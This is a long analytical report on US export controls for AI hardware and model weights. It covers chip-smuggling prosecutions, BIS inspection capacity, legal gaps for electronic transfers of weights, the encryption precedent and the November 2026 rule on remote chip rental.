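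A check of Hsu's finances might have exposed him sooner. Court documents cited by The Wire China describe a $1.5 million transfer to Hao Global on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 chips. The warning sign was that a company with almost no assets was spending so much. A seller would have had to ask where the money came from, because neither a list of banned companies nor a test of the chips would have revealed anything wrong with the order.

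Commerce Department agents stopped one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta in February 2025. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of his chips reached China anyway.

The accusations about false labels are against another defendant, Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company. According to the criminal complaint, people working for him replaced Nvidia's labels on chips in American warehouses with labels bearing the name of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". The paperwork allegedly listed the goods as generic computer parts. An undercover agent watched workers changing labels at a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day.

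Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, an executive at a Virginia company whose parent company is in Beijing. They allege that he helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed to have the inspectors conceal that the goods were going to China. Hsu pleaded guilty, but the claims about Gong and Yuan were still accusations when the department announced them.

A customs officer who compared a SANDKYAN label with the paperwork might have found no discrepancy. A laboratory test would have exposed the chips, because they would still have performed like Nvidia's. BIS requires such a test for licensed H200s, but smugglers avoid it because they don't apply for licences.

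### Dummy servers in the Supermicro case

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with Supermicro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to send its servers to China. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor described in the indictment as a "fixer".

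The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an alleged scheme to divert servers to China. A company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and false documents named it as the user. Supermicro shipped many of them through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics company then put the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in three or four weeks of spring 2025.

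Supermicro's compliance team wanted to see the servers at the buyer's warehouses. According to the indictment, the conspirators had already sent the real servers to China, so they set out thousands of non-working dummies of the same size and shape. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing for a later Commerce Department inspection by using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then attaching them to the dummies and their boxes.

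Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea supports the central claim that the scheme existed, but Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Rubenfeld (2026) reports in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* that Liaw's trial is now set for March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

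Supermicro said in its *Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant. It has since dismissed several employees for breaking company policy, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has demanded documents about its customers, according to Fortune (2026).

The serial numbers on the dummies may have been genuine, so reading a sticker proves little. Plugging in a single dummy would have exposed the deception. With a real server, an inspector could also request a signed attestation report from the chips. The signing key is inside the chip, so it can't be moved to another device like a sticker. The report would not prove that the server would still be there a week later. Chip location checks are meant to verify that.

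### How many chips get through

Court cases give a minimum for the value of smuggled hardware. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced that prosecutors had accused Greg Lui, a California businessman, in October 2026 of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. With Hsu's $50 million and the $510 million in the Supermicro indictment, the total is about $860 million. If every server in the $2.5 billion of Supermicro orders went to China, the total rises to $2.85 billion.

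In one alleged purchase, Lui paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100s, or $281,000 each. Such servers usually hold eight chips, so the price was roughly $35,000 per chip. At that price, the three cases involve roughly 25,000 to 80,000 chips. The true count would be lower if many of the servers held newer, more expensive chips. Most of the money in the calculation comes from allegations that no court has tested.

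The range covers only schemes that investigators found and prosecutors charged, so it isn't an estimate of all smuggling. BIS licensed nearly 880,000 chips for China in 2026, more than ten times the upper figure, so smuggling would have to be far larger than the known cases to match the number licensed.

After Lui's arrest, Nvidia called smuggling "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically" and said its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions. It has also rejected claims about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that built data centres in Southeast Asia for customers including Alibaba. Nvidia says it looked into the shipments in 2025 and debunked the claim that chips went to China, according to *Commerce Paused Its Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026), on the conservative site RedState.

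Megaspeed bought up to $13 billion worth of Nvidia servers, according to records that CBS News cited, so this one customer affects any estimate more than all three prosecutions do. It denies wrongdoing, and points out that inspections by Nvidia and by American and Malaysian authorities found no evidence of illegal transfers. Those inspections are weaker evidence because the public doesn't know how the inspectors chose the servers or whether they switched them on. Nvidia was also investigating one of its own large customers, so it had a stake in the result. The Justice Department has since taken over the case as a criminal inquiry.

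### BIS's capacity to inspect

In a post-shipment verification, BIS visits a site to check that exported goods are where they should be. It carried out one at a Megaspeed facility in Singapore on 24 June 2025, according to RedState's *House Foreign Affairs Is Pulling on a Thread* (2026). The Commerce Department had asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed the month before, so both companies knew of the government's interest before the visit. Advance notice can help a dishonest buyer, as the Supermicro allegations illustrate.

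At $281,000 each, the $510 million shipped in the Supermicro case would buy about 1,800 servers. An officer who spent ten minutes checking each one would need more than seven working weeks. Sampling is much quicker. If one server in twenty is a dummy, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one dummy. This works only if the officer, rather than the buyer, chooses the boxes and then tests what is inside.

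In November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked BIS for the results of every check it had made or attempted on AI chips and servers in Asia, including cancelled ones. Until BIS releases them, nobody outside the government can calculate what share of exported servers its officers see in person.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security received $44 million more for enforcement in the 2026 fiscal year and began hiring agents and overseas officers. It has requested another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double the enforcement team and add specialised engineers, according to Miller & Chevalier. Even so, in November lawmakers were pressing the agency about alleged staff shortages, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs* reports.

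More officers won't help if their superiors stop the cases. NDTV Profit's *Washington Went Easy On Nvidia?* relays a CBS News report in which a person familiar with the Commerce Department said officials had significantly scaled back 50 to 60 investigations after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Some investigators reportedly took their leads to the FBI instead. A spokesperson for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the claim that Lutnick interfered "completely false". Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia's contacts with officials affected the Megaspeed inquiry.

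## Why rules for physical goods fit software badly

Border checks on chips rely on a few facts about hardware. A server is in one place at a time, moving it takes days, and officers can open the crate on the way. A second server costs as much as the first. Seizing a server keeps it from the buyer, and one that gets through performs much as it did at the factory.

US export law covers software as well as physical goods. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export to include sending an item out of the country "in any manner", so a company that uploads controlled model weights to a server in Brazil needs the same permission as one that mails them there on a disk. The law is harder to enforce for weights because they have few of the properties that make a shipment of servers easy to stop.

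### A server and a terabyte

Suppose a developer stores a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter. The weights come to 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. A 10-gigabit connection, which is ordinary for a data centre, carries 10 billion bits a second:

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>10</sup> bits per second = 800 seconds

That is about 13 minutes, though slow disks and network overhead would add to it. A 1-gigabit office connection would take more than two hours. Real models can be larger. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, transferring it over the faster connection would take about 37 minutes.

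The server that the San Jose company is sending to Malaysia weighs more than 100 kilograms. The seller has to pack it, hand it to a freight company and wait for a flight that lasts most of a day. Customs officers in both countries can hold the shipment.

| What border control assumes | A server with eight H200s | A terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|
| The item is in one place | A theft leaves a gap in the rack | A copy leaves the original where it was |
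| Moving it takes time | Days | Minutes |
| It passes an inspector | Customs officers can open the crate | Network companies carry it, usually encrypted |
| Copies are costly | Each costs as much as the first | Each costs a disk |
| Officers can seize it | The buyer loses the server | The buyer may have another copy |
| Its function is fixed | Its speed stays within the chip's limits | New training can add abilities |

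Inspection is the hardest of these to reproduce. A monitoring device on an international cable could measure how much data went from one address to another, but it could not read the data if it was encrypted. If the file was unencrypted, the device could only compare its hash with a list of hashes of controlled models, and the sender could change the hash by compressing the weights first.

If an encrypted copy of the weights is already abroad, the inspector would have to intercept the decryption key instead. Giving someone the key can require the same authorisation as sending the weights, but a typical key is 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters, so an employee could read it over the phone.

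Rules that count components also work poorly. A machine built abroad can come under US jurisdiction because it contains controlled American parts. For most items and destinations, it stays outside if those parts make up no more than 25 per cent of its value, which its maker can calculate from invoices. BIS applies the same percentage to foreign technology combined with American technology. But if a French company trained a closed American model further, almost every number in the file might change, leaving no separate American part to price. The new model might be 95 per cent American by training computation but mostly French by what customers would pay for the additions.

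Rules for physical goods still have some effect on model weights, because someone must load the weights onto chips to use them. A server with eight H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, or 141 per chip. A terabyte of weights would only just fit, with little room for the working data that each request needs. A recipient without such a server can't use the weights at any reasonable speed until it buys or rents one.

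### Electronic exports need no customs filing

An exporter of goods normally files the shipment's details with the government before the goods leave. According to BIS's *Part 758*, the filing includes the parties' names and addresses, a description of the goods, their value, the legal authority for the export, and, when the rules require one, the export classification number.

The Foreign Trade Regulations require a filing for "all exports of physical goods" but entirely exclude "Electronic transmissions and intangible transfers." Both quotations come from the August 2026 text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

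The exclusion for electronic transfers in section 30.2(d) of the regulations applies even if the item needs a BIS licence. A licence requirement stops exporters from using the exemptions in Subpart D, such as the one for low-value shipments, but section 30.2(d) has no such restriction.

The same weights can require different paperwork depending on how a company exports them. When weights need a licence, a company that ships them on a disk must submit an export filing, whatever the disk is worth. If it sends them over a network, it still needs the licence but doesn't have to file. A disk of software or technology that needs no licence is generally exempt from filing too, although another section in the eCFR requires a filing for mass-market software.

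The filing system exists partly to help officials find and confiscate suspicious shipments before they leave. With an electronic transfer, they have no filing to compare with a licence and no declared destination to question. They would have to learn of the transfer from the company's records, an informant or an investigation, probably after the recipient had the file.

An illegal export is also easier to carry out without a filing. Alan Hao Hsu's shipping papers described his smuggled chips as "Computer Servers", and such false papers give investigators evidence and prosecutors a further offence to charge. Someone who secretly sends weights abroad doesn't have to make a false statement to any official.

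The government could require a filing for each transfer of controlled weights. A dishonest sender would ignore the requirement, but prosecutors would have a simpler case because they could show that a transfer took place and that nobody had filed. Filing would be practical for whole copies of a model, which companies move between countries fairly rarely, but not for each answer from a hosted model, even if a court decided that those answers were exports.

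### How publication removes the control

Export rules can stop applying to a file entirely once it is public. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software and technology made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. Open-source programmers depend on this exclusion, and the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* applies it to software from projects the foundation works with.

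The Harvard Law Review essay describes the exclusion's constitutional purpose as protecting the free access to information that the First Amendment values. The exclusion also has a practical purpose, because requiring a licence to email a file that anyone can download would burden people who obey the law and stop nobody else.

For model weights, however, the exclusion can reward the riskier choice. Suppose the developer of Marram, the invented model, had trained it with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and ECCN 4E091 had been in force. The company wanted to give the weights to one university laboratory in Brazil, which had agreed to keep them on a locked server. Brazil wasn't on the list of favoured countries, so the company would have needed a licence, and according to a summary on Mondaq, BIS would have started from a presumption of denial. If the company had instead posted the weights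 publicly, the laboratory could have downloaded them without anyone needing a 4E091 licence.

BIS never enforced 4E091. The entry was still in the regulations in August 2026, and BIS removed it with its November rule on rented chips. The exclusion for published files doesn't depend on that entry. If closed weights count as technology, a company still needs a licence to send them privately to a firm on the Entity List, but not to publish them where the same firm can download them.

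Few companies would give away an expensive model to avoid a licence application. The exclusion is more likely to affect a publisher who wants to release weights carefully. A download page that admits everyone who logs in looks similar to the subscriptions open to anyone that BIS lists as examples of publication. A page where the publisher rejects some applicants looks much less like publication. The Mondaq summary also notes that an open-weight model's exclusion from 4E091 would have depended on its licence terms. A model could therefore stay under export control because its publisher vetted recipients or forbade redistribution, and would be exempt if the publisher did neither.

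BIS has made exceptions to keep some published encryption software under the regulations, along with files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a gun. It could write a similar exception for weights that are ready to run and above a certain level of danger. But the exception would have to stop the first upload, because BIS couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. The exception would also do little about a foreign publisher whose model contains no American technology.

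### The encryption precedent

The US government has tried before to control software that people could copy and send over the internet. In the 1990s it restricted exports of strong encryption, which police and intelligence agencies feared they could not break. An older version of the rules, reproduced by the online law library Chan Robles, treated encryption software like encryption hardware because of its "functional capacity" to encrypt information, not because of any ideas it contained.

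Because of this distinction, the regulations covered encryption source code on a disk but not the same code printed in a book. Activists therefore exported the encryption program PGP as books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into a computer. Nobody could do the same with a large model. At two characters per weight and 3,000 characters per page, a trillion weights would fill about 670 million pages.

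Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department, which ran the controls at the time, told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A district judge ruled that source code is speech. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled, two to one, that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning that it required people to get official permission before speaking.

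The panel's ruling never became binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 before they could. A judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003.

The ruling would also help an AI developer less than it helped Bernstein. The panel emphasised that programmers read and write source code to exchange ideas, and it limited its decision to source code. People don't read weights in that way, which makes weights more like object code. Legion LegalTech made the related argument in its June 2026 lawsuit that Fable and its answers were informational materials, but it dropped the case before any judge ruled on it.

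The government gave commercial reasons for relaxing the controls. *Encryption Policy*, a Commerce Department Q&A from October 2000, explains that the European Union was creating a free-trade zone for encryption and that American companies would otherwise be at a disadvantage. Under the new rules, a company could ship most products to the EU and eight other countries as soon as it had requested a classification (*Encryption Policy*, 2000). Someone who published source code free of charge only had to notify the government by the time of export. The Federal Register (2000) notice also exempted object code compiled from such source code, provided the object code was also free of charge.

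The relaxed rules had the same paradox as the exclusion for published weights. A programmer could post encryption source code where anyone in Sudan, then under a US embargo, could download it, but she needed a licence to email the same code to someone there. BIS has since removed publicly available encryption source code from its regulations, and it asks for notice only if the code uses non-standard cryptography.

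### What download screening could establish

BIS kept a check on some downloads, mainly to keep certain encryption products from foreign governments. The rule is still in force as section 734.17. According to BIS's *Export of encryption source code and object code software*, putting controlled encryption software on a website that people abroad can reach counts as exporting it, unless whoever posts it takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers. For one group of products, which includes general-purpose encryption toolkits, the precautions must include:

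- checking the address of every computer outside the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom that requests the software, to make sure it doesn't belong to a foreign government (for example, an address ending in ".mil")
- telling the recipient that the software is under export control and that passing it abroad may need a licence
- getting the recipient to confirm that the software isn't for a government user and that they understand the controls

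A website can do all of this automatically, and it might stop a careless government employee who tried to download a toolkit at work. An intelligence officer using a home connection would pass the address check and could tick the box. The website also couldn't detect whether someone who had honestly downloaded the software gave it to a government the next day.

The address check is a poor match even for the legal definition it supports. A state-owned arms manufacturer was a government user under the 2000 definition, but it might pass the check if it had an ordinary commercial web address. The check might also refuse a public hospital because its address ended in ".gov", even though the definition did not include public hospitals.

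Officials created a category of "retail" encryption products with looser rules because companies sold them through many channels, "making it impossible, in practical terms, to control who the end-user may be." These products typically sold thousands of units a month. A popular open-weight model can reach far more people, and nobody has to manufacture the copies.

Section 734.17 applies only to encryption software, and BIS hasn't written an equivalent for model weights. Publishers can already use a gated page on Hugging Face to collect promises from downloaders like those described in that section. A stricter rule could require the publisher to verify each applicant's identity and employer, but this would still control only the first download.

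### The case for treating weights like goods

Encryption was particularly hard to control. The programs were small, many programmers could write one from published mathematics, and foreign companies sold competing products. None of this is true of the most advanced closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that a small number of firms in two countries produce the most capable systems, and those two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run them. BIS would therefore have to supervise only a handful of identifiable companies.

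A company can also use the size of the weights to detect theft. A server that sends 50 words a second to each of 100 users, at six bytes a word, normally puts out 30,000 bytes a second. If the company blocked anything above that rate, it would have time to notice a theft, because a thief would need about 386 days to send a terabyte through the server, compared with 13 minutes over an unrestricted connection.

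The limit has weaknesses. A thief who controlled 400 servers could send a different part of the weights through each and finish in about a day. Images and video need a higher limit than text. Engineers also need a faster route for copying the weights to new data centres, and an insider could use that route or carry a disk out. Most importantly for export control, the company runs the monitor itself, so the limit can help the company catch a thief but won't stop it from exporting its own weights without a licence.

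Legal penalties can deter a company even when no inspector checks its exports. Cadence was penalized after its unlicensed exports had taken place. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled Fable and Mythos the same night it received Commerce's letter, although no official checked what passed between its servers and its users. A company with American offices, employees and investors has much to lose by ignoring BIS.

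A licence requirement is therefore most likely to work when an established company plans to move closed weights abroad. If the company wants to run a model in a data centre in Brazil, it will negotiate a contract, choose a building and install servers, which takes months. BIS could review the site's security before the company copied the weights, much as it reviews a planned chip sale. The 13-minute transfer matters less because it comes at the end of a long process that leaves records.

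The same requirement would have little effect on a thief, who wouldn't apply, or on the next person to receive a stolen copy. Officials who later identified that person might have no power to arrest them or search their computers. Chip smugglers can also ignore the law, but they need another physical chip for each new buyer, whereas weights stolen once could be copied for any number of buyers.

Foreign models also limit the benefit. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that no single country is likely to stop the spread of models that people can copy and share across borders. The argument is strong for models already available for download, but it doesn't show that foreign models can do everything the best closed American ones can.

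Evidence from July 2026 suggests that open-weight models couldn't match the best closed models at hacking at the time. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 also completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

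The testers had switched off the closed models' external safeguards, so the results are a reasonable guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights, which wouldn't come with those safeguards. They don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the models. The results also indicate what a licence requirement on closed weights could still have protected that summer. If a downloadable model reached the same level, the requirement would mainly stop American companies from sending foreign customers something those customers could already get elsewhere.

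## Controls on renting AI chips remotely

A company barred from buying advanced AI chips can still use them by renting. It signs a contract with a data centre in another country, sends its programs and data over the internet, and gets back the results, which can include a trained model. The chips never leave the data centre, so there is no shipment for customs officers to stop.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sending advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rule didn't expressly cover a Chinese company that only rented time on the chips. Companies built data centres in neighbouring countries to meet Chinese demand, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

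BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) confirms that the rule was published and took effect on 19 November. Early summaries gave different dates. BIS dated its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), 15 November and filed the text for public inspection on 16 November.

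### The data-centre control

The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for a restricted company. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' total processing performance, which BIS uses to classify chips.

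A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in that group, including China, Russia and Iran. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) gives the number as 22, so a data centre should screen its customers against the official list.

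The words "to or for" extend the control beyond the data centre's direct customers. According to Katten, the control also applies when an unrestricted customer trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to that company.

Suppose a Norwegian data centre has 2,000 Nvidia H200s. It rents 500 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company and 600 to a Dutch start-up. The subsidiary's chips come to 7.9 million TPP, which is under the threshold. But if the Dutch start-up is using its 600 chips to train a model for the same Beijing company, those count too, and the total is 17.4 million. The data centre's next order of chips then needs a licence, even though both customers are outside China and each rents less than the threshold.

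The law firms differ slightly in how they describe counting chips toward the threshold. Katten and National Law Review (2026) refer to access for a single restricted company, whereas Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refer to "companies". Two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H200s each would be under the threshold if counted separately but over it if counted together, so a cautious operator would combine them.

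The rule also counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading one customer across them. Linked data centers are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites without such links apparently count separately, even if the same Chinese company rents from both.

A supplier who knows of a prohibited use can't avoid the controls by building the server abroad, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of American parts doesn't apply.

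The control has a geographical limit. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes it as applying to operators of chips outside the United States. A chip sold to a data centre in Virginia hasn't been exported, so section 744.24 doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents it, though other export rules might.

### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

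The H200 and the standard server version of the older H100 have the same peak speed, so both have a TPP of 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can provide up to 757 of either chip without crossing it. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the figure at about 750. The limit for the faster B200 is about 333.

| | H100 or H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
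| TPP per chip | 15,832 | About 36,000 |
| Most chips within the threshold | 757 | About 333 |
| Most full eight-chip servers | 94 | About 41 |

BIS says the rule prevents the use of chips at a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models. For training, the threshold does roughly that. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of the peak, 757 chips working for a year would perform:

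757 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds ≈ 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That is just under 10<sup>25</sup>, the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in BIS's abandoned control on model weights, would take more than ten years.

The threshold does much less to stop a company from running a model that someone else trained. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at 8 bits each its weights fit in the memory of three servers, or 24 H200s. A restricted company could run 31 copies on 757 chips. It could probably run more by renting from several unconnected data centres, because separate copies don't need to communicate.

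WilmerHale nevertheless calls the threshold notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for low-volume orders let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. A government notice to exporters, *New BIS License Type C75*, gives that earlier limit as 26,900,000 TPP per end user per year, or about 1,700 H200s. But the earlier limit applied to shipments to buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. The new threshold caps the computing power that restricted companies can get without a licence, and there is a stronger case for keeping that cap low.

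### Data centres below the threshold

An older rule may still apply to a data centre below 12,000,000 TPP. BIS says section 744.23 already requires a licence when a restricted company buys the chips or is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the data centre's total computing power. This remote-use test depends on the customer's share of computing power, rather than the absolute amount used in the new rule.

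| H200s in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Over 50 per cent? | Over 12,000,000 TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 500 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | No | Yes |

BIS encourages companies that may have broken section 744.23 to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* criticises this as a retroactive ban, because companies had understood for years that they could rent AI chips to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

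The companies' position has some support. BIS's 2026 guidance on sales to Chinese-headquartered companies specified that it did not require genuine data-centre operators acting consistently with the regulations to stop using or servicing their chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The guidance doesn't approve renting to Chinese companies, but it contains no clear warning against it.

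### The exception for recommender systems

The new licence requirement doesn't apply to computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system". BIS defines this as a tool exclusively designed and used to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the software that picks the next video on a social media site. A system that generates text, images, software or anything else new doesn't qualify. BIS made the exception because it says recommenders don't pose the same threat to national security.

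The supplier has to tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP the customer gets and what checks the supplier made. "Exclusively used" is the hard part to confirm, since the same H200s can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. The operator can see how hard the chips are working but may not be able to read the programs, especially if the customer uses confidential computing. Remote attestation could identify the software if the customer agreed to run only an approved version.

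It's also unclear how long the exception lasts for existing customers. Katten points out that under one passage in the rule's introduction, operators serving recommender systems can continue for 90 days but then need a licence. That contradicts the exception, and Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### What the supplier has to know

A supplier violates section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge under the export regulations includes awareness that such use is highly probable. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by avoiding obvious questions.

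BIS expects the supplier to obtain and keep records of how the Norwegian data centre checks its customers before shipping it more H200s. The records should cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. This is wider than the test for needing a licence, which depends on where a company is headquartered. A German customer with a 20 per cent Chinese shareholder might need closer questioning even if it is not a restricted company.

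If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to treat that as a red flag and resolve it before shipping. Otherwise BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use. This removes the advantage of dealing with a secretive customer for suppliers that want to stay within the law.

A supplier that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change of use may need one. Suppose the Norwegian data centre receives its chips lawfully in December. In March a car maker stops renting 800 of them, and the data centre wants to rent those to a Chinese company. The data centre would need authorisation, because BIS would treat the change as an in-country transfer even though the chips would stay in the same racks with the same owner. This applies even if the data centre bought the chips second-hand and had nothing to do with the original export.

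Operators that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which existing prohibition these licences would overcome. The threat still matters to a large operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but it matters less to a shell company set up for one contract, which may never order chips again.

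### Who can check the customer records

The data centre's operator knows how many chips each account uses because it assigns them and bills for them, but it knows much less about who is behind the account. For the Dutch start-up, it would have to find out who owns the company and whom the company is training a model for, and the customer may be named only in a private contract.

The supplier is one step further from the data centre's customers. It can read the data centre's records but can't easily tell whether they are complete, and it wants to make the sale. An operator may also be reluctant to show its customer list to a chip maker that does business with its competitors.

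The Bureau of Industry and Security requires an outside laboratory to test shipments of licensed chips going to China. The duties that the law firms describe under section 744.24 include no comparable independent audit of customer records. Katten suggests that companies write audit rights, bans on resale and the right to suspend a customer into their contracts.

An auditor could check some of the records without trusting the customer. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so a customer billed for 576,000 H200-hours in that month used an average of 800 chips, which is over the threshold. The auditor could then trace who paid the bill. This check would catch an operator that left a large Chinese customer off its list. It would probably miss ten apparently unrelated companies that rented 80 chips each for the same Chinese buyer.

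Governments could also supply evidence. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Those figures could show that chips are missing or idle, but not which companies are using them.

BIS can demand records and investigate, though it already struggles to inspect exported servers. Section 744.24 also lets it send "is informed" letters, so it can act on intelligence about a data centre without proving what the supplier knew.

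### The licence requirement for five countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the chips are for. Until 19 November, a seller in San Jose could ship a server with eight H200s to an independent Malaysian company without a licence. The seller now needs one, even if all of the company's customers are Malaysian.

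BIS says these countries pose a higher than normal risk of diversion. It will decide applications case by case, considering national security, how effective each country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate with American enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. The government says it may impose import restrictions, tighter licensing or other penalties on countries that tolerate evasion. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also requires a licence for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only certain preapproved parties.

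For the five countries, no licence is necessary if the final recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report that contains:

- the parties to the sale and their ultimate parents
- the destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and product code
- the TPP, quantity and date

The report is due by the first business day of the following month, so a supplier that makes a sale on 30 November has one day to report it. These reports should help BIS decide where to inspect, because they provide a regular record of which American companies have chips in each country. But they cover only shipments, and a cloud company can change its customers many times after the chips arrive.

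The exemption also doesn't free American companies from the data-centre control. According to WilmerHale, section 744.24 has no exception for foreign data centres that US-headquartered companies run. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive 2,000 B200s without a licence, but it needs one before renting 400 of them to a Chinese company.

### Doubts about authority and workability

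BIS defends the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company already needed a licence to receive advanced chips, but it could get much the same computing power by renting them. BIS argues that a company could use that power to train and run models that support weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

The legal objection is that the export regulations control items, and renting out a computer is a service. BIS had accepted this distinction in its earlier advice on cloud computing. WilmerHale adds that BIS had advocated for the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress still hasn't passed.

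BIS has the strongest legal case for controlling new shipments, because it has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them. Refusing a licence for chips that a data centre plans to rent to a Chinese company is a similar restriction. Requiring authorisation when a foreign operator changes customers years after a lawful sale is harder to justify. BIS has to argue that the chips were transferred even though they didn't move, which comes close to regulating the rental itself. A court might uphold the licence requirement for new shipments but reject the authorisation requirement for later changes of customer.

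Some practical difficulties concern models that customers run rather than train. Suppose a French company uses 1,000 H200s in Norway to offer a chatbot, and one of its 50,000 customers is a Chinese bank. Katten and Jones Day both say the control extends to models provided to restricted companies, but neither explains whether all 1,000 chips would count or only the tiny share used to answer the bank's requests. Many ordinary AI services would need a licence if all the chips count, and someone would have to measure the bank's share if only that counts.

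BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue it. By early December, law firms were advising data centres to screen their customers again and track how much TPP each customer uses. Holland & Knight told companies to prepare for possible enforcement inquiries, and Morrison Foerster encouraged them to comment on the threshold and on how the rule counts linked sites. Comments close on 19 January 2027, which leaves BIS 29 days to make any changes before existing operators need their licences.

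## Duties to check a model under EU law

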